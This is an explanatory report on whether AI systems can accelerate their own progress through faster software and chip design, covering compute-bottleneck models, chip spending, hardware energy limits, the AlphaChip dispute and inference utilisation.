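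Performance engineering makes AI models more efficient. A faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, and the model's answers stay essentially the same. Performance engineering can also improve capabilities indirectly, because a developer can use what it saves on training to build a larger model that can do new things. Forethought gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5, as an example of using better software for efficiency, and GPT-4, a more capable successor, as an example of using it for capability.

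Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping because people still have to do the tasks that AI cannot. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited computing power cannot raise research output above this limit:

highest possible output = (output of the human researchers alone) / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If σ is 0, extra work on the automated tasks cannot make up for too little work on the rest, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with research tasks in place of parts of a program.

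| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Highest possible output when σ = 0 | Highest possible output when σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 6x |
| 90% | 10x | about 370x |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the main estimate. The difference between the columns shows how much the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured well for AI research.

Capability gains alone fail for a different reason. If AI systems learn to do more tasks while the number of chips and the computation each task needs stay the same, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, research output then cannot exceed the combined labour of the people and the AI systems. With the number of chips fixed, the AI workforce grows only if efficiency improves.

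Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must therefore be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Efficiency had the lower value in 80% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, and both values were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy.

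If efficiency is the weaker of the two, work that makes AI cheaper to run matters more to the loop than its reputation suggests. But Tadepalli's estimate covers everything that lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, including smaller and better-trained models. Faster code is only part of that, and the hardware bound limits it, whereas Cunningham and colleagues note that other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude. An AI system that was good only at tuning kernels could produce what they call a "growth spurt", which would end when the code got close to the bound. To keep the loop going, AI systems would also have to find better algorithms and training methods.

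### Software compared with chip design and chip production

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production.

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before AI research benefits | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, through faster code | kernels, compilers and the programs that run models | engineers test and install the new code | hours to weeks |
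| Software, through a better model | training methods, data and model design | the developer trains a new model | often months |
| Chip technology | the design of chips and the way factories make them | factories make the new chips and data centres install them | years |
| Chip production | the number of chips that factories can make | companies build factories and equipment | years |

Software's main advantage is that improvements feed back into AI research with little delay. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can use improved AI systems for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. If a new chip takes two years to go from design to data centre, software that doubles in efficiency every six months would improve 16-fold before developers could use the chip for research. Faster code has the shortest delay because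 it works with the chips and models a developer already has.

The hardware loops have advantages of their own. Forethought puts r for hardware at about 5 to 7, so past research on chips has brought more improvement for each doubling of effort than research on AI software. This high r could make the hardware loop powerful over a decade or more if chips still have room to improve, though the loop would be slow because every round takes years. New chips also add computing power for experiments and training, whereas the software loop has to work with a fixed stock.

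Money connects the feedback loops, because a developer whose AI systems become more useful or cheaper to run can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies, though they expect such economic feedback to be slower than feedback through research. A kernel that cuts the cost of serving customers can therefore free some chips straight away and bring in extra profit to pay for more later.

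## The argument that the gains are limited

Sceptics can accept that AI systems write fast code and still expect only a modest or one-off gain. They argue that the code will soon reach the limits of the hardware, and that research also needs experiments, which use computing power that AI researchers cannot replace. They add that developers gain far more computing power by buying chips than by tuning programs.

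### The ceiling on faster code

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit with kernels that run at 50% efficiency, which can only become twice as efficient. Similarly, a compute-bound program at 40% utilisation can gain at most 1/0.4, or 2.5x, which is about 1.3 doublings. Neither a human nor an AI programmer can exceed that limit without changing the computation or the chip.

A feedback loop needs many more than 1.3 doublings. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so 1.3 doublings amount to about ten months of ordinary progress. They also report that by 2026 algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or more than nine doublings.

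By Amdahl's law, gains also stall if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal resources at first, and AI improves only the second. Making the second process 1% more efficient initially raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once it is ten times as efficient, another 1% adds only 0.09%. Overall efficiency can never exceed twice its starting level.

The usual reply is that the limit keeps rising. On the Rubin GPU, the peak rate for 8-bit numbers is about 4.4 times the rate for 16-bit ones. If a model still works well enough in 8 bits, the maximum speedup for the program at 40% utilisation rises from 2.5x to about 11x. New algorithms can also raise the limit, as FlashAttention did by reducing memory reads and writes. Chips keep improving too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times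 what the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

The point about new chips is the weakest part of this reply. Suppose engineers raise a program's utilisation from 40% to 80%. The next chip has four times the peak rate, but the program starts at 40% on it and has to be tuned to 80% again. The program is then eight times as fast as it was at the start, with a factor of four from the chip and two from the code. After ten generations the code's contribution would still be a factor of two, because utilisation would fall back to 40% with each new chip. An AI system that retunes code quickly would let a developer use a new chip's full speed sooner, which is valuable, but the gains from tuning would not compound.

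Lower precision gives a lasting gain, but a number cannot take up less than one bit. New algorithms have no such obvious limit. The ceiling argument is therefore strong if AI systems only tune fixed computations, but weak if they can find better ones.

### The shortage of computing power for experiments

Epoch AI argued in a post that once a developer's chips are all busy with experiments, extra researchers can help only by choosing or designing the experiments better. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the post and tries to answer it.

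The precise version uses a formula that economists apply to labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on computing power. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, and it stays the same however much of each there is.

If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With unlimited labour the second term disappears, leaving:

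highest possible output = α^(1/ρ) × K

With equal weights, α is 0.5. An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and 0.5^(−1) is 2, so unlimited AI labour would only double research output. The table gives output for this elasticity and two higher ones, with labour, computing power and output all starting at 1.

| Research labour | Output when σ = 0.5 | Output when σ = 0.7 | Output when σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
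| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 5.0 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 32 |

Epoch AI's post assumed an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other, of 0.7. That figure is an estimate for American manufacturing. A fixed supply of compute caps the gains from adding labor only if this elasticity is below 1. Nobody has a reliable figure for AI research, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) got estimates on both sides of 1 from the same data.

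A cap on research output would also stop the feedback loop from accelerating for long. In the growth model with λ and β both equal to 1 and a cap of 2, unlimited AI labour at first doubles the pace of progress. Once software efficiency has doubled, improvements are twice as hard to find, so the pace returns to its original level. After another doubling, the pace is half the original. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

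Performance engineering could raise this cap, because faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. Forethought therefore argues that the sceptics have held fixed an input that would grow. The cap is proportional to K in the formula, so code that runs every experiment 1.25 times as fast raises the cap from 2 to 2.5. But the ceiling on faster code also limits this gain. Speeding up the program at 40% utilisation could raise the cap to 5 at most, and any further increase would have to come from algorithms that need less computation.

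Sceptics can also answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Suppose a developer has enough chip time for 20 experiments, each 5% of the size of its largest run. If its code becomes twice as fast, it can run 40 experiments of the old size in the same chip time. But it can also double the size of its largest run, and an experiment at 5% of the new size takes as much chip time as the old one did, so it can still run only 20. Whitfill and Wu's second model works this way.

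Forethought doubts that experiments have to be so large. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict version of the bottleneck argument, though researchers may have used up easy ways to save compute, such as learning to predict large runs from small ones.

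Forethought also doubts that elasticities from manufacturing apply to AI research. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Forethought thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The last column of the table suggests that, in that range, large gains are still possible before the bottleneck stops further progress.

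These are judgements rather than measurements. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute for training 100,000-fold in under a year. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a milder outcome, more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, at about 60%.

### How savings compare with purchases of chips

Even if faster code helps research, it may be a small part of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. The product of the last two rates is 5.2, so higher spending and better chips are enough to explain the whole increase. The match is rough because the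 periods differ, but it leaves little for higher utilisation to explain.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year, nearly three times as much as two years before (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Not all of this goes on AI chips, which are easier to compare with software than total spending is. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6x in a year. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, at about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025.

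Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in the training time of a large language model as a typical software saving. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better algorithms. The next table shows how long growth in the stock of chips takes to add as much computing power as the 1% saving and two larger ones, if each applied to a developer's whole workload.

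| Software saving | Equivalent chip growth at 2.6x a year | Equivalent chip growth at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less running time | 4 days | 3 days |
| 1.25x speedup | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 2.5x speedup, the ceiling at 40% utilisation | 50 weeks | 34 weeks |

A 1% saving is thus worth a few days of chip purchases. Developers can make many such savings, but not indefinitely. They could make a program at 40% utilisation 25% faster only four times before it came close to its hardware bound, whereas they can keep gaining from new chips for as long as they have money to buy them.

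Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the strongest case for the importance of chips. They study the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power, so if growth in computing power slows by half, growth in the time horizon does too. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, they project a delay from 2029 to 2033 in the arrival of AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability. Because the model assumes that labour is not the constraint, it cannot be used to determine whether AI labour could replace experiments. In the model, a one-off speedup from faster code would act like a single addition to computing power, bringing each milestone forward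 without changing the growth rate afterwards.

Small savings can still be worth a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A 1% saving across all of that spending would be worth about $400 million a year, and a 1.25x speedup would be worth about $8 billion.

The main reply to the comparison is that chip purchases cannot keep growing at this rate unless money, electricity and factory capacity grow to match. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Leading developers have grown their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they can no longer increase their share, Epoch AI calculates, growing their computing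 power 4x a year would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. That would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Some of these limits are already visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 and that this spending is reducing their cash flow. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has also slowed, from about 6x in 2023 to 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees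 hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

If spending on chips grew more slowly, software speedups would matter more, but chips would still be important. If spending stopped growing and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the computing power that companies bought each year would still grow by about half. A 1.25x software speedup every year would then provide just over a third of the combined growth, measured in doublings, compared with about a fifth when capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. Faster code also needs no extra electricity or building permits. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon and thinks it may lead AI companies to work harder on serving their models efficiently.

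## How close computer hardware is to its limits, and whether AI can design better chips

The case for speeding up software is strongest if chips are about to stop improving. Whether they are depends on the measure, because transistor size, clock speed, energy per operation and performance per dollar have changed at different rates.

| Measure | Earlier record | Latest trend |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a given area | doubled about every two years | about 1.3x in total from late 2025 to 2029, on TSMC's roadmap |
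| Clock speed | 1 MHz in 1977, 1.8 GHz in 2004 | 1.83 GHz on NVIDIA's H100 (2022) |
| Operations per joule of energy | doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 | doubling about every 2.7 years |
| AI performance per dollar | doubled about every 2.5 years from the early 2010s | doubling every 1.7 years since 2023 |

### Transistor size and clock speed

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began volume production with its N2 manufacturing process in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). The next full generation, A14, is due in 2028 and will fit about 1.23 times as much logic as N2 into the same area. TSMC (2026) says that A13, due in 2029, will take up 6% less area than A14. Together these steps would increase logic density about 1.3 times in roughly four years, while the pace of Moore's law would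 have quadrupled it.

TSMC's A16 process, meant for AI chips in data centres, delivers power through the back of the chip. It is 7% to 10% denser than the process it improves on, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Volume production will start in 2027, a year later than planned. TSMC says the process will be ready in 2026 and that the start of production depends on customers.

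The names of these processes no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that neighbouring transistor gates in the "3 nm" generation are about 48 nm apart. The paper cites an industry roadmap that projects a fall to only 38 nm by 2037. If transistors shrank by that proportion in both length and width, density would rise by just 1.6x. Manufacturers therefore want to stack transistors vertically. TSMC has made test memory cells about 30% smaller by placing the two types of transistor that a logic circuit needs one on top of the other.

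Clock speeds have barely moved in two decades. The H100 runs at up to 1.83 GHz, about the same as the 2004 Apple computer in Chen's comparison. TSMC promises that its A14 process will be up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. Neither improvement would make unchanged programs run faster every year, as they once did.

### Energy and price

Energy efficiency is still improving, though more slowly than in the twentieth century. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years for leading AI chips, along with a growth rate of 40% a year. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since doubling every 2.7 years is growth of only 29% a year. NVIDIA's B200 does about three times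 as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, which fits the lower rate better.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and finds a faster trend. It uses the specifications of 102 chips released since 2007. For the best chip of each year, 16-bit operations per watt grew by 55% a year. Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, raised that figure sharply, a gain NVIDIA cannot repeat. The power drawn by each year's top chip also rose over the period, from 171 to 1,100 watts.

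The 49% annual gain in performance per dollar since 2023 was uneven. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The trend is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, because three years cover little more than one change of chip generation. Lower precision did not inflate the estimate, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same.

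Chip prices also include profit. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip Google designs for itself, gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

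### Where the speed of AI chips came from

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, estimated how much each kind of improvement has contributed to chip speed for a workshop on AI and electricity. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) compares the K20X chip of 2012 with the B200 of 2024, which can do about 5,000 times as many operations per second when running AI models. Where Dally gives two figures, the table uses the higher one. The last column shows how many doublings of speed each source accounts for.

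| Source of the gain | Speedup over 12 years | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32x | 41% |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5x | 30% |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3x | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | 8% |
| More chip area | 2x | 8% |

Smaller transistors thus account for about an eighth of the growth in this breakdown. The figure understates their importance, because without denser chips NVIDIA could not have fitted in nearly as many matrix circuits. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion. Still, smaller transistors would have done little for AI if designers had used them to build more of the old circuits.

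Several of these gains are hard to repeat. AI developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go further. Going from 4 bits to 1 would halve the size only twice more. Skipping zeros works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, so developers have to prepare a model for it, and many get no benefit.

The gains from specialised instructions are similarly limited. Dally puts the energy for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add at 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process. Fetching the instruction and its numbers uses another 30 picojoules, twenty times as much as the arithmetic. A Tensor Core instruction spreads this overhead across a whole block of a matrix, reducing it to 22% of the arithmetic energy, or 16% in the 8-bit version. Removing the remaining overhead would save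 less than a fifth of the total energy.

Claims about the pace of AI hardware often mix these sources. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, compares chips at different precisions, from 16-bit down to 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it is. Even at a constant 16 bits, the arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. In Dally's figures, removing the gains from shorter numbers and skipped zeros leaves a 75x speedup, or a doubling about every two years.

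Hardware progress has been slower for scientific programs that need 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip. In NVIDIA's best chips, it has fallen since the H100 because the company now devotes the space to AI. Leiserson and colleagues' argument that programmers can no longer count on new chips for more speed therefore applies better to these programs than to AI.

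### Larger packages and slow memory

The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at once (the reticle limit), and the largest AI chips have reached it. NVIDIA's B200 joins two chips of that size. TSMC now produces packages with 5.5 times the reticle area and plans to reach 14 times in 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In 2029 it plans to offer a system the size of a silicon wafer, with 40 times the reticle area.

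TSMC and others in the industry describe this as scaling by other means, which is reasonable because buyers care about what the whole device can do. But doubling the silicon in a package roughly doubles its manufacturing cost and power use, so it does not by itself improve performance per dollar or per joule. The main saving comes from keeping data inside the package. TSMC says that optical links built into the package will be twice as power-efficient as today's plug-in ones and cut delay tenfold.

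These savings matter because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of each year's best chip grew by 69% a year, while its memory bandwidth grew by 30%. A program therefore had to do about 30% more operations per byte each year to keep the chip busy, which corresponds to the corner of the roofline model moving to the right.

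The trend has paused at 16 bits, where the Rubin GPU's corner is lower than the B200's. But at 8 bits, Rubin's corner is at about 910 operations per byte, because NVIDIA increased the 8-bit rate much more. A new chip speeds up memory-bound programs only as much as it increases memory bandwidth.

Moving data also uses most of the energy in such programs. Ho and colleagues give about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for reading one bit from main memory. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as performing one operation on it.

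### The physical limits on energy

Landauer's bound is the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real transistors need more, because at such low energies heat would often flip a bit at random. Ho and colleagues say that reliable storage probably needs 10 to 100 times the bound, and that switching a logic gate today takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

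Wires set a second limit. A chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it, and it loses that energy when the wire discharges. The model that Ho and colleagues use adds the two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up at a given voltage. They estimate that one operation on 4-bit numbers must switch 30 to 3,000 transistors and charge the same number of wires. The other ranges are below, with rough present values.

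| Quantity | Present chips | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | at least 10⁻¹⁶ per gate | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | about 200 | 20 to 200 |
| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Transistors and wires each need about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation when every quantity is in the middle of its range. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got an average limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is a sixteenth of that, or about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

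The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction at one standard deviation, which gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100. One reason is that it is unclear how far voltage can fall. The energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut it by a factor of 49, but stopping at 0.6 volts would cut it by a factor of only 1.4. Transistors leak more current relative to the useful signal as the voltage falls, and some engineers think practical chips will need at least 0.5 volts.

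The estimate also mostly counts wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out moving data the longer distance to main memory, so it is too optimistic for programs that wait on memory. It also excludes several technologies that could go beyond it, such as optical computing and reversible logic, which recovers energy instead of releasing it as heat, though nobody has made these work for large general-purpose processors.

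A factor of 207 is 7.7 doublings. Starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in about 2043 at one doubling every 2.7 years, or in about 2034 at the faster rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. So present chip technology is closer to its end than its beginning, but energy limits give no reason to expect a halt in the next few years.

Energy will also eventually limit how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, computing would become 11 times cheaper, and any further drop in price would have to come from better efficiency or cheaper power.

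### What a better designer could change

An AI system cannot lower Landauer's bound, but it can reduce the number of transistors a chip switches per operation and the length of the wires between them. Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how much room for improvement there is. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, there are about 50,000 for each operation, while a bare multiplier needs around 4,800.

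So even a perfect designer could gain only about a factor of ten by removing this overhead. Much of the overhead is useful because it fetches data, corrects errors and lets the chip run programs its designers did not foresee. A chip without it would suit only one kind of calculation, and a change in AI models could make the chip obsolete.

Engineers design a chip in stages, first deciding what it should do and what its main parts are. They then describe its logic in a language such as Verilog, and software converts the description into gates. The last stage, physical design, positions every part and connects the parts with wires, producing the layout that goes to the factory. AI systems have produced results mainly in writing the logic and placing the parts.

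### AlphaChip and its critics

AlphaChip is a Google system that places a chip's large blocks, most of which hold memory. A good layout keeps connected blocks close together without crowding the wires. There are far too many possible layouts to check them all.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. A neural network looks at the circuit and puts the blocks on a grid one at a time. Once the last block is in place, a conventional program positions the millions of small logic cells around them, and AlphaChip gets a score based on an estimated cost:

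cost = wire length + a × congestion + b × density

The weights a and b set how much crowded wiring and crowded cells add to the cost. Training adjusts the network so that it produces layouts with a low cost more often. Google trains it on earlier designs first, so that it does not start each new chip untrained. The formula stands in for the final measurements of speed, power and area, which take much longer, but a layout with a lower cost does not always do better on them.

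Google's 2021 paper in *Nature* reported layouts that matched or beat those of human experts and took less than six hours to produce. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, notes that Google released code in January 2022 but no dataset, and that the code was not enough to reproduce the results. The San Diego team rebuilt the missing parts and compared the method with others on public designs.

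Much of the dispute is about simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts with any layout, moves or swaps blocks at random and keeps every improvement. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but less and less often as it runs. *Stronger Baselines*, a 2022 manuscript by other Google researchers, found that annealing could beat the new system. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, reviewed this work and the San Diego team's in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He concluded that Google's method did worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and was slower.

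In a 2024 rebuttal, Google DeepMind objected that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier designs, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. It also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google has used AlphaChip for its TPUs, its Axion processors and other chips it has not announced.

The objection about prior training was reasonable, because a system that learns from experience should have some before a test. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, have since tested the latest release both from scratch and after fine-tuning. They also compared it with a stronger version of annealing, which runs many searches at once and copies the best ones. The computer scientist Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that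 if AlphaChip works, "we would all be astonished at how good it is". Google could settle much of the argument by publishing results on the public designs.

The gains Google reports for AlphaChip are modest. In 2024 it said that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks of its TPU v5e with wires 3.2% shorter on average than its engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium TPU with wires 6.2% shorter. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that wires account for about half of a chip's switching power. If that half falls in proportion to wire length, wires 6.2% shorter would save about 3% of the switching power in those blocks. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it saves engineers' time, but there is no public evidence that it beats the best alternatives.

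### AI agents that write circuits

Language models can work on the earlier stage in which engineers write the code that describes a circuit. The best-known example comes from AlphaEvolve. Google's engineers gave it the Verilog code for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and it rewrote the code to remove some unnecessary bits. The engineers confirmed that the new version gave correct results and included it in the design of a future TPU.

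Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve gives no figure for the area or power saved by AlphaEvolve's change to the circuit. It reports that the software that converts Verilog into gates later made the same saving independently, so the change probably made no difference to the finished chip. The change still shows that a language model can make a correct improvement to a production circuit.

This kind of task suits AI because, as with kernels, programs can check the results. One program can prove that two small circuits always give the same outputs, and others can estimate area, power and speed. Designing a new part is harder, because there is no reference version to compare it with and engineers first have to work out what correct behaviour is. Mistakes also cost far more than in software, since fixing a bug in a finished chip can mean changing the layout and waiting months for the factory.

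A test suggests that AI agents are still weak at the wider job of chip design. NVIDIA and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI agents for this work, released the test in October 2026. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough, but the score is still low for a model that is strong at ordinary programming.

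Lack of training data may explain part of the difference. Programmers have published an enormous amount of software, but most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them (Huxiu, *RSI 的新闭环*, 2026). Start-ups now supply AI developers with practice tasks that imitate chip engineers' work, and OpenAI is developing a specialised model with Synopsys.

The established toolmakers Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens have also begun to sell agents. Synopsys plans to release a set of seven by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026). Downing's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) notes that the toolmakers' agents "all answer to older tools". This arrangement makes sense because conventional tools can check an agent's work, but it also means that the agent spends much of its time waiting for them.

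### From a design to a working chip

The largest reported gain is in design time. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* says that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and Huxiu puts the usual figure at 18 to 24 months. OpenAI and Broadcom completed Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, in about nine months, which Huxiu presents as a sign that AI is shortening the work. But one project is too few to establish a trend, and nobody has published a comparison that separates AI's contribution from the effects of Broadcom's experience, its existing circuits and the choice of a simpler chip.

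Faster chip design does not shorten the manufacturing and testing that follow. If design takes 21 months and manufacturing and testing take another 12, cutting design to nine months would shorten the whole process from 33 months to 21, and even instant design would leave 12. New manufacturing processes take longer still. TSMC announced its A14 process in 2025 and plans to start production in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, though construction can begin while engineers are still designing the chips.

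Faster design could matter most by making custom chips affordable to more companies. Huxiu estimates that the chip industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labour, and 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble hiring engineers who know the most advanced design tools. If AI did more of this work, more AI developers could design their own chips, as Google does, and avoid paying NVIDIA's margin. The 2.5x difference in performance per dollar between Google's chip and NVIDIA's overstates what they would save, because it excludes design costs, but even a fraction of that saving would be worth much more than shortening a chip's wires by 6%.

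## How much speed is left to gain in AI software

New chips take years to arrive, so short-term progress depends on how much faster AI software could run on the chips developers already own. An engineer can remove waste from a computation, replace it with a faster one that gives nearly the same result, or find a method that needs fewer operations. The amount of speed left to gain differs greatly between these three approaches.

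### Utilisation in training and serving

Training already uses a fair share of the hardware's capacity. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38–43% utilisation for a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 chips. At full utilisation, that run would have been 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. The achievable speedup is smaller, because the chips have to exchange results during each step, and a fully loaded chip often slows its clock to stay within its power limit.

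Utilisation is much lower when a model generates text for users. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each server in its own service, with eight NVIDIA H800 chips, generated about 14,800 tokens a second. Its model uses 37 billion parameters per token and does two operations per parameter, which comes to 1.1 petaflops, or about 7% of the server's 8-bit peak. Attention adds more operations, but most of the server's arithmetic capacity still goes unused.

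One reason is that a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but generates a reply one token at a time for each user. Processing the prompt means multiplying one matrix by another, while generating a token means multiplying each matrix by a single column of numbers. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Tensor Cores accept only blocks of certain sizes, so a program has to pad smaller inputs with zeros. With a single token, most of the block is zeros.

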